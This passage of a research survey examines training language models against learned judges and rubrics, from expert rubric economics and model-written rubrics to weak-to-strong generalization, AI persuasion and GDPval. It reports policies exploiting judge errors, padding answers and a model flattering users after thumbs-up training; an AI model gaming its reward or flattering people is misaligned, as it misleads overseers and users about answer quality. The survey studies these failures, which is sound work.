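| Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning | whether a critique improves another copy's answer | no |

The methods that correct the judge most reliably usually need a checker, which restricts them to tasks where developers could already have trained without a judge. Expert answers are the best substitute for a checker because they come from outside the model and are plentiful for many unverifiable tasks, but the experts' skill limits how much the model can improve. Methods that rely on the model's own verdicts avoid this limit, but nothing in them stops the judge and the policy from drifting together.

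### Rewriting the rubric during training

A milder form of co-training keeps the judge's weights fixed and changes the rubric. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to compare the current policy's answers with a reference policy's and turn the important differences into new criteria. If the policy starts padding its answers, a comparison can reveal this and the next rubric can penalise it. On benchmarks including AlpacaEval, GPQA and Arena-Hard, they report gains of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics.

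*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Someone writing a rubric before training can't know what the searches will find, but evolving rubrics can incorporate what the model has found. They also favor criteria on which the model's current reports differ. The model did much better than earlier open models on four benchmarks of long reports, and matched or beat some commercial systems.

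Rewriting the rubric addresses one of the two faults that Mahmoud and colleagues found in rubric training, missing criteria. It doesn't fix the other, a judge that gives full credit for half of a two-part requirement, because the same judge applies the new rubric. The new criteria also depend on which differences a language model rates as important. If that model tends to favor padded answers, it may add a criterion that rewards padding.

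### A flaw that self-play missed in Go

Even a program trained on an exact win condition can still have weaknesses. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

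The attacker beat KataGo without playing Go well. It lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and slowly surrounded the ring, while KataGo treated the group as safe until it could no longer be saved. The trick also worked on other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

The rules had scored all of KataGo's practice games correctly. But self-play only corrects mistakes that the opponent punishes, and KataGo's opponent was a copy of itself with the same blind spot. A co-trained judge has the same limitation, since it learns mainly from the answers that the current policy writes. The judge is also in a worse position, because training rewards the policy for exploiting its mistakes from the start, whereas KataGo faced a dedicated attacker only after training. And when the policy fools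 a judge into overrating an essay, there is no lost game to reveal the error.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defenses against the flaw: training on positions built to show it, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

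## Can rubrics written by paid experts be scaled up?

Something outside the model has to correct its judge, and one direct way is to have professionals write down what a good answer needs. AI companies now buy this work in bulk. In Go, developers could keep training for as long as they could pay for computing. If each new batch of expert rubrics reliably improved the model, they could do much the same in law or medicine by paying for both computing and experts.

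### How experts write and check a rubric

The best-documented expert rubrics come from collections built to test models. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the data company Scale AI had 182 professionals write 1,100 legal and financial tasks. The lawyers held law degrees, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would ask, and then 10 to 30 criteria for grading the answer to each. For each criterion, the expert chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's range. The weights ran from +10 to −10.

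Each criterion had to be true or false, cover a single point and include everything a judge needed to mark it. It also had to be one where most readers would agree on whether an answer met it. A second expert edited the task, and a program checked that the criteria followed the rules. Independent experts then reviewed the finished rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) collects tasks meant to be difficult for the best models of July 2025. Its 38 experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague, each requiring a report of several pages. One asks for an investment memo on how a vaccination fund raised money on capital markets. For each task, the expert wrote 15 to 60 criteria, justified each one, and then used them to grade reports by three models. The researchers banned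 language models from every stage of the work. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point, so even well-qualified people rarely get a rubric right at the first attempt.

Akyürek and colleagues' comparison of expert-written collections also includes HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the criteria, and APEX, from the data company Mercor.

| Collection | Fields | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task |
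|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | medicine | 5,000 | 48,562 | 10 |
| PRBench | law, finance | 1,100 | 19,356 | 18 |
| APEX | consulting, finance, law, medicine | 200 | 5,818 | 29 |
| ProfBench | physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | 80 | 2,448 | 31 |

Experts who accept a criterion can still disagree about whether an answer meets it. When two experts marked the same answers to 101 PRBench tasks, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.589. OpenAI's o4-mini, which Akyürek and colleagues chose as their judge because it was cheap, agreed with the experts slightly better, at 0.603. ProfBench's experts reached 0.912 on a related measure, perhaps because half of its tasks are in physics and chemistry, where right answers are more definite. Since a cheap model can mark PRBench's criteria about as consistently as an expert can, writing the criteria is the part of the expert's work that is harder to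 scale up.

### The market for expert work

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting business and now connects professionals with AI developers. In May 2026, two of its engineers wrote that the company was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026, *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million a day*). In November, its chief executive claimed a network of more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). If both figures are right, fewer than one in a hundred of those experts works in a typical week, so the size of the network is a poor measure of how much expert labor is available.

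Less promotional evidence comes from a financial document seen by the news outlet The Information. According to a Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue, or roughly $410 million, to contractors. This is consistent with the engineers' figure of $2 million a day, which comes to about $360 million over six months.

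In November, Foody claimed gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, or $3 billion a year at that rate. He also claimed more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion that month, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV lists valuations of about $24 billion for its rival Surge AI, a Forbes estimate, and about $29 billion for Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Snorkel AI, a smaller rival, says its annualized revenue rose from roughly $20 million to over $350 million in a year, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand for complex AI*. These companies also sell other services, such as grading answers and building simulated software for models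 to practice on, so their revenue doesn't show how much developers spend on rubrics or whether the rubrics work.

Contractors earn up to $100 an hour, according to Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Business Insider's reporting. Business Insider surveyed more than 60 data workers around the world, who earned thousands of dollars a month but often found the work monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes morally draining.

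Mercor's project leads could also forget a bonus or mistype the amount, because they recorded finished tasks in hand-edited spreadsheets and issued bonuses manually, as Brazeal and Shimozawa acknowledge. The engineers say the company now keeps a permanent record of every bonus issued on its platform. These working conditions could make the rubrics worse, since a bored or frustrated expert has little reason to spend another hour looking for a missing criterion.

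### What 10,000 rubrics would cost

If an expert earns $111 an hour, slightly above the top rate that Business Insider reported, and takes two hours to write a rubric, the rubric costs $222. At that rate, 10,000 rubrics cost about $2.2 million before review, which is roughly what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. If contractors receive two-thirds of what the developer pays, the rubrics cost the developer about $3.3 million.

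Two hours is probably too little for difficult professional work. Wang and colleagues report that their experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the prompt and grading the three reports.

| Hours per task | Expert's pay per task | Pay for 10,000 tasks | Developer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $222 | $2.2 million | $3.3 million |
| 10 | $1,110 | $11.1 million | $16.7 million |
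| 20 | $2,220 | $22.2 million | $33.3 million |

Even the largest bill is about 6% of what model developers paid Mercor in the first half of 2026. A leading AI company could easily afford 10,000 expert rubrics, though a university group probably couldn't.

Grading with rubrics can cost far less than writing them. *Autorubric* reports a total judging cost of about $12 for its training run, which used roughly 320 prompts with expert-written criteria. At $222 each, those rubrics would have cost about $71,000 to write.

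### Why expert rubrics might scale

A rubric costs the same however many answers it is used to grade. The Autorubric run made five passes through its prompts and sampled eight answers each time, so each rubric was used to grade 40 answers, at $5.55 per answer on the illustrative price. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, each rubric was used for 80 answers. Paying an expert to grade every answer would cost far more. A developer can also reuse the rubrics to train the next model, as long as that model can still learn from them.

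But reuse within a single run has limits. In *Autorubric*, the average training score rose from 0.774 on the first pass to 0.825 on the third, then fell on the last two. This was one small run, so the decline may not be typical.

There is also plenty of professional work to write rubrics for. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with work that nobody has tested models on yet. He adds that companies have their own systems and standards, which no general model can know. His business depends on this being true, but the work does vary widely. PRBench's questions cover 114 countries and territories and 47 US jurisdictions, and a correct answer about tax in one of them may be wrong in another. Writing 100 rubrics for each of 800 occupations would cost about $18 million in experts' pay if each rubric took two hours, or $178 million if each took 20.

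Developers may not need to cover every specialty separately. When Goel and colleagues trained a model on medical research plans, its plans for machine-learning research also improved. Expert rubrics can also serve as examples for a model that writes new ones, so a few thousand might guide the writing of many more. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a system that looks up existing rubrics for similar questions before it writes a new one.

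### What experts can't put in a list

Experts often recognize good work without being able to say exactly what makes it good. An editor may feel that an essay makes its main point too late, but readers wouldn't reliably agree on whether it does, so the PRBench rules would exclude that criterion. Such rules make grading consistent, but they favor qualities that are easy to itemize. In ProfBench, 63% of the criteria concern reasoning and 34% concern finding the right information. Only 3% concern style, although clarity can decide whether anyone acts on the advice in a consulting report.

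*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) proposes learning the criteria from experts' finished work instead. Its method, RL-XAR, uses one model to write rubrics and another to write text. Training adjusts the rubric writer to widen the gap between the scores for expert writing and those for the text-writing model's output, and repeats this until no discernible gap remains. The text-writing model then trains on the resulting rubrics. It improved greatly on sections of academic papers, continuations of prize-level stories and Wikipedia sections. The researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may still favor their own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

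RL-XAR doesn't require experts to list criteria, and a great deal of expert writing already exists. But it resembles the adversarial training in RARO, with a written rubric in place of the critic's private reasoning, so it has the same weakness when the goal is to surpass human ability.

### Better models use up the rubrics

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so a criterion that every answer in the group meets has no effect on training. As the policy improves, this becomes true of more criteria, and experts then have to find harder tasks or finer distinctions.

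Models still scored well below the maximum on the professional collections when these were published in late 2025. The best model, GPT-5, scored 65.9% on ProfBench, and the best scores on PRBench were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. But Akyürek and colleagues found that newer models consistently did better, and another year of progress has probably raised these scores.

Finding harder tasks can become the main expense. Suppose an expert takes half an hour to write a prompt and, only if current models fail it, another hour and a half to write its rubric. Each finished rubric then takes 2.5 hours and costs about $280 if models fail half of the prompts, 6.5 hours and about $720 if they fail one in ten, and 26.5 hours and about $2,900 if they fail one in fifty.

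People in the industry see the same trend as an opportunity, because companies that sell data can charge more when it is scarce. Andy Harrison, an investor in Snorkel, told Reuters that data is becoming "more rare, more specialized, more difficult to find". Developers will therefore pay more for their next 10,000 rubrics than they did for the last 10,000.

However much experts are paid, their rubrics are limited by what they know. A rubric gives full marks to an answer that meets every criterion, and nothing extra to one that goes beyond what its writer thought of. If the writer believes a standard treatment is best, an answer that correctly recommends a better one loses points. Similarly, a rubric written by professional Go players would have undervalued AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner sequences. Pooling many experts' rubrics doesn't remove this limit, because the reward on each question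 still depends on what somebody already knew.

### Replacing the experts with models

Developers don't need to pay experts for rubrics if models can write equally useful ones. In the most direct comparison, Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well in training as physicians' rubrics. Model-written rubrics did worse without the reference answers, which suggests that expert knowledge helps but that reference answers can supply it instead of expert-written rubrics.

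*RubricHub* (2026) is the largest test of model-written rubrics. Li, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, produced about 110,000 rubrics for questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction-following and general chat. At $222 each, the same number of expert rubrics would cost about $24 million.

Their method has three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, separately write criteria while looking at a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. Another prompt then merges their rubrics and removes duplicates. Finally, a model studies two of the best available answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, it might turn "Is the code correct?" into a check that the code also handles unusual cases efficiently.

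Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on medical prompts and added the stages one at a time.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| one call to GPT-5.1 | 60.9 |
| with principles and a reference answer | 63.8 |
| with several models' rubrics merged | 65.0 |
| with harder criteria added | 66.2 |

The policy had scored 22.8 before training, so the simplest rubrics produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Some of that gain must have come from learning to answer as an assistant, because the policy started as a base model. Alibaba's assistant version of the same model scores 46.7.

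When Li and colleagues rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, the score after training rose from 47.7 to 62.1. This is a fairer measure of what better rubrics add, because the questions stayed the same. Models wrote both sets of rubrics, so how a model writes them can change the score by far more than the one point that separated physicians' rubrics from model-written ones in Gunjal's experiment.

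*Writer-R1* (2026) also reports that results in creative writing depend on how the rubrics are written. Imitation training with rubrics that a model wrote in a single call each scored 0.006 points lower on WritingBench than imitation training without rubrics. When the model first discovered possible criteria and then consolidated them, training scored 0.091 points higher than without rubrics.

Li and colleagues' best policy, a 14-billion-parameter model whose training began with a round of imitation, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. This doesn't show that it is better at medicine than GPT-5. In the imitation round, it had copied answers by GPT-5.1 that scored well on the rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, which is graded against an answer key, it scored 58.5 to GPT-5's 85.7. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on RubricHub's medical prompts, and when their panel graded without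 the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers.

RubricHub may have made that problem worse. Li and colleagues trained only on criteria that reward an answer, because adding penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on penalties. Leaving out penalties avoids those mistakes, but it also deepens the shortage of criteria that penalize faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues blamed for long, error-prone answers.

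### Stricter people and biased models

Model-written rubrics can differ from people's in ways that a benchmark score doesn't show. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train AI agents to act safely, compared three models' rubrics with human-revised ones on 200 training examples. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, because people tightened vague or overly permissive criteria. Generous marking is the easiest for policies to exploit, so these revisions may be valuable even if they hardly change the average score.

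GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to the human-revised ones, with an average weighted error of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks five times, the versions differed from each other by 0.120 on a similar measure, so people's revisions changed the scores about as much as rerunning the model did. But the revisions consistently made the scoring stricter, whereas rerunning the model presumably raises some scores and lowers others. The researchers compared only scores and didn't train policies on both kinds of rubric.

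A model may also write rubrics that favor its own answers. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch-Bench, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored far higher than any other model, with more than 97% of the available marks on every dimension. A policy trained on such rubrics would learn to write like Gemini, whether or not that improved its reports.

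This may be why researchers often train on model-written rubrics but keep experts' criteria for testing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, trains a policy on RubricHub and on science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues, then tests it against physicians' criteria not used in training.

The published training experiments also made it easier for models to replace experts, because the models writing the rubrics were much stronger than the policies being trained. GPT-5.1 knows far more medicine than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it can take the physician's place. A company training the strongest model has no stronger model to write its rubrics, and needs knowledge that its models lack. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all useful training data will include some human input for the foreseeable future, and that all of it will also need automation. Although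 he sells that combination, in which experts devise tasks and rubrics and models do much of the checking, it fits the evidence better than relying on experts or models alone.

### More rubrics or better ones

A developer deciding how many rubrics to buy would want to know how performance changes with the number of expert rubrics when the policy, the judge and the quality of the rubrics stay the same. The evidence from RubricHub is only suggestive. Li and colleagues improved performance by rewriting the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' questions, and improved it further by training on the full RubricHub dataset. But the added questions came from different sources, so the further improvement may not be due to their number. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, gained little from adding rubrics indiscriminately.

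The theory behind preference models suggests diminishing returns. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, the most a policy can gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If rubrics followed the same rule, going from 10,000 to 100,000 rubrics in one field would raise the maximum gain by only about 12%, ignoring constants. But the rule assumes that new data resembles the old. A thousand rubrics from a profession the model has never trained on could help more than another 90,000 from medicine.

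## Has any model trained on a judge become better than the judge or the experts?

To show that a model trained on a judge has surpassed experts, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, researchers would have to compare the model's work with the experts' work, using human judgments or real outcomes. They would also have to show that the advantage came from training on the judge. Most results so far miss at least one of these requirements. The Llama policy scored about 90% on creative writing by exploiting another model's errors in judging. In Goel's study, experts compared a trained model's research plans with those of its starting version, not with plans written by experts.

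A policy can also become better than its judge without becoming better than the experts, because the judge may be a small model that does the task badly. Beating only the judge is easier than beating the experts, and the evidence for it is stronger.

### How a policy could pass its judge

Recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, and a policy can exploit that difference by writing many more drafts than an expert would and having a judge pick the best. Suppose the quality of the policy's answers is normally distributed, and an expert's typical answer is two standard deviations above the policy's average. About one in 44 of the policy's answers is at least that good. If a perfect judge picks the best of 100 answers, the pick should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the policy's average, which beats the expert's typical answer. Training on such picks can then teach the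 policy to write answers that good on the first attempt.

An imperfect judge makes the search less efficient. If the judge's random errors vary as much as quality does, the answer it scores highest out of 100 is only about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the policy needs roughly 250 answers to match the expert.

Random errors also matter less over a whole training run than in a single verdict. If a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent verdicts will be right about 98% of the time. Training combines many verdicts in a similar way, so a policy can learn a distinction more reliably than the judge can draw it in a single verdict. But the policy learns the judge's average preference, so if the judge consistently prefers the worse answer, more verdicts make the policy more likely to write it.

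### When the judge can't tell two answers apart

The solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues used to study errors about the best answers, also shows what limits a policy. For any two answers A and B, the ideal trained policy satisfies:

p(A) / p(B) = p₀(A) / p₀(B) × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

Here p₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. If the judge gives A and B the same score, the last factor is 1, so training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

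Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are brilliant, 69% are good and 30% are weak. The judge rejects the weak answers but scores the brilliant and good ones equally. Perfect training removes the weak answers, which raises the share of brilliant ones from 1% to 1/70, or about 1.4%. Further training can't raise that share. GRPO has the same limit, because answers with equal rewards get equal advantages.

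Even a slight average preference for brilliant answers would make them more common. If the judge scored them 0.1 higher on average and β were 0.1, they would make up about 3.8% of the total, and a weaker penalty would raise the share further. So the judge has to favor brilliant answers on average, even if it can't recognize them reliably. A judge that tends to mistake unfamiliar ideas for errors would make brilliant answers rarer.

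A policy might still get past this limit by generalizing. It could learn what a good answer is from cases the judge gets right, then apply that to cases the judge gets wrong.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this kind of generalization at OpenAI, using small models as stand-ins for fallible human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. They measured success like this:

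performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student for confident predictions, even against the supervisor (up to nearly 80%) |
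| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the weakest supervisors, above 40% with supervisors closer to the student | passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, rarely above 20% | extra training without labels, though much of the gap remained |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting, so a model can become better than the source of its labels. The results were worst on the preference task, which is the most relevant one here because it is what a preference model does. On that task, a strong model trained on a weak judge's judgments became only slightly better than the weak judge.

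The strong models knew a lot about these tasks from their original training on human text, so the weak labels mainly had to bring that knowledge out. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made their task artificially easy, since superhuman skill might not appear in human text. They also found that students eventually learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the preference task, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data.

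They didn't study reinforcement learning, which is probably harder. Unlike a student that copies labels, a policy earns reward by finding examples on which its supervisor is wrong.

Later theory helps explain why a student can outperform its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one line of work that attributes the gain to the student's inability to fit the supervisor's mistakes, so that the student disagrees with its supervisor mostly where the supervisor is wrong. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that the student's improvement is at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor. It also finds that the supervisor must already be fairly good, and that too much training makes the student overfit.

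These gains can disappear when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that students often do worse than their supervisors when tested on a different kind of data from their training examples. The paper's method, which trains on several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each, beat other methods by more than 30% on the shifted data. Reinforcement learning itself causes such a shift, because the policy's answers move away from those the judge was trained on.

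In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) present a method for training a student to surpass a weak teacher without relying on the teacher's verdicts. They look at how training changed the teacher and strengthen the student's updates in the same direction. But the updates come from a separate verifier, and the teacher only speeds up changes that the verifier already supports.

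### Persuasion

The clearest evidence of AI beating experts at an open-ended task comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had AI models and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, so the result depended on how far they changed their minds rather than on anyone's opinion of the arguments. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

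| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, with the AI limited to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average effect.

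In a final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The study tested only text conversations between strangers, so a friend or a salesperson speaking in person might be more persuasive.

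This victory is hard to credit to training on a judge. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to supply information, and they describe no reward model for persuasion. The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Speed doesn't make the victory less real, since Go programs also benefit from computing faster than people, but any language model can write quickly, whatever reward its developer used.

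The group's earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did use a learned judge. The judge was GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a conversation would change a participant's mind. At each turn, a model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies and the judge picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

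This shows that a learned judge can make a model more persuasive, but the researchers used the judge only to select replies, not for reinforcement learning. They also didn't compare the models with human experts in that study. The judge was trained on measured changes of opinion, which are better evidence than raters' impressions. Even so, using it to select replies lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' conversations by 2.2 percentage points.

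Developers' own training may have contributed more. In the same study, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of about the same size. The researchers predicted from the trend across models that 100 times as much computing in the initial training would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI's later training must therefore account for most of the difference. Learned judges may well have been part of that training, but the researchers couldn't observe what the company had done.

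### Professional work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with professionals on work from 44 occupations, such as making spreadsheets and presentations. The professionals who supplied the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks as Well as Humans* describes how other professionals from the same fields compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which, and rated the model's as better, as good or worse.

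| Model | Announced result | Wins or ties against professionals | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | professionals |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | professionals |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | not stated |

The figures come from Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). OpenAI says expert human judges graded GPT-5.2, but it doesn't say in the GPT-5.5 announcement who graded that model. OpenAI also offers an automated grader for GDPval, so the December result for GPT-5.2 is the latest one clearly based on professionals' verdicts.

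Counting ties with wins makes the models look stronger but doesn't change who was ahead. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost if fewer than 41.8% were ties. The professionals were ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, which lost more than half of its comparisons.

Beating one experienced professional on a typical task is far from beating the best people in a field. GDPval's tasks are also easier to specify than most work. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage quoted by Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*, that real tasks are rarely "clearly defined with a prompt and reference files". The graders compared finished documents and didn't see what happened when someone relied on them. Appearance may also have helped Claude Opus 4.1, which Gizmodo says was especially good at formatting and slide layout.

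More recent rankings compare models only with each other, so they can't show whether a model has moved further ahead of professionals. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, which rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Sol's work would win about 56% of comparisons with Astra's.

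Nobody outside these companies can say how much of the GDPval gains came from training on judges. Developers buy large numbers of expert rubrics for this kind of work, so rubric training probably contributed. But the models also improved at coding and using software, skills that developers can train with checkers, and they may have had better initial training. OpenAI reports the scores in its announcements without saying how much each of these causes contributed.

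### Mathematics, writing and medicine

DeepSeek's proof-writing model comes closest to meeting all the requirements. It was trained on a learned judge's scores, and its answers to a Putnam exam, graded by mathematicians, scored higher than every human entrant's. But the entrants were undergraduates working under exam conditions, while the model could write and revise many proofs of each problem. The mathematicians who supplied the judge's original labels could still tell whether the proofs were right, so the model hadn't gone beyond their understanding. It is also unclear how much the judge contributed to the score.

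Models have also produced new mathematics. OpenAI says that an internal version of GPT-5.5 helped find a proof of a longstanding fact about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. The proof was later verified in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. This establishes that the result is correct, but not whether training on a learned judge enabled the model to find it.

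In writing, models trained on a judge have at best matched professionals. RARO's poems and the stories in Damani's study lost most of their comparisons with human work, as judged by language models rather than expert readers. People with biomedical training couldn't tell the grant abstracts in Bou's study from real ones, but the researchers didn't ask them which were better.

The medical experiments provide even less evidence. They used language models to grade answers, sometimes against criteria that physicians had written, and compared the trained policies with other models. RubricHub's policy outscored GPT-5 on HealthBench, but no doctor answered the same questions for comparison. To show that a judge-trained model gives better advice than physicians, researchers would need to have specialists grade advice from both without knowing its source, or track patients' outcomes.

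### Nothing yet resembles AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's training method, so we know where its strength came from. No experiment described here similarly shows that training on a judge took a model past the best professionals on an open-ended task. The models that beat debaters and professionals were trained with unpublished mixtures of methods. In the published experiments, the reward is known, but most of the trained models were small and started far below expert level.

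A large developer could test the question directly by training two copies of its best model in the same way, except that only one would have a stage of training on a judge. At several points during that stage, leading professionals would compare both copies' work with that of other leading professionals. If the judge-trained copy steadily approached the best human work, passed it and kept improving while the other copy didn't, the result would look much more like AlphaGo Zero's.

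## Can an open-ended task be given a checkable outcome instead?

Developers who can't find a judge that stays reliable during training can change what they grade. David Silver, a lead author of the AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They call a rater's verdict on an answer "prejudgement" because the rater gives it before anyone has acted on the answer. They argue that a policy trained on such verdicts can't discover a strategy that its raters underrate.

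Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which measure what happens after an AI acts. An expert who approves a cake recipe without tasting the cake is prejudging it. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is giving a grounded reward, although that is a human opinion too. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the pupil's exam results. Silver and Sutton argue that an AI trained on experts' answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in theistic terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

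A grounded reward can still be unsafe to optimise. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of possible signals, but OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, which came from people who had used the answers, probably helped make ChatGPT flatter its users. Silver and Sutton expect a neural network to choose and combine signals to suit each user's goal, and users' feedback to correct it. That network would be a learned model that makes errors, so the scheme would still rely on a learned judge, though in a smaller role. A reply titled *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disputes that such a scheme would make powerful AI follow human wishes.

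### Turning the task into a game

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, present SpyRL, a method that turns writing into the party game "Who Is the Spy?" Five players controlled by one policy each summarise the same government report, but the program blanks out a continuous 20% of the text for one player, the spy. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy was. Since the program picked the spy, it can check every vote exactly.

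A vote earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The summaries earn rewards according to the votes they attract:

spy's reward = −β(m − c)

another player's reward = β(m − c)/4 − λ(own votes − c)

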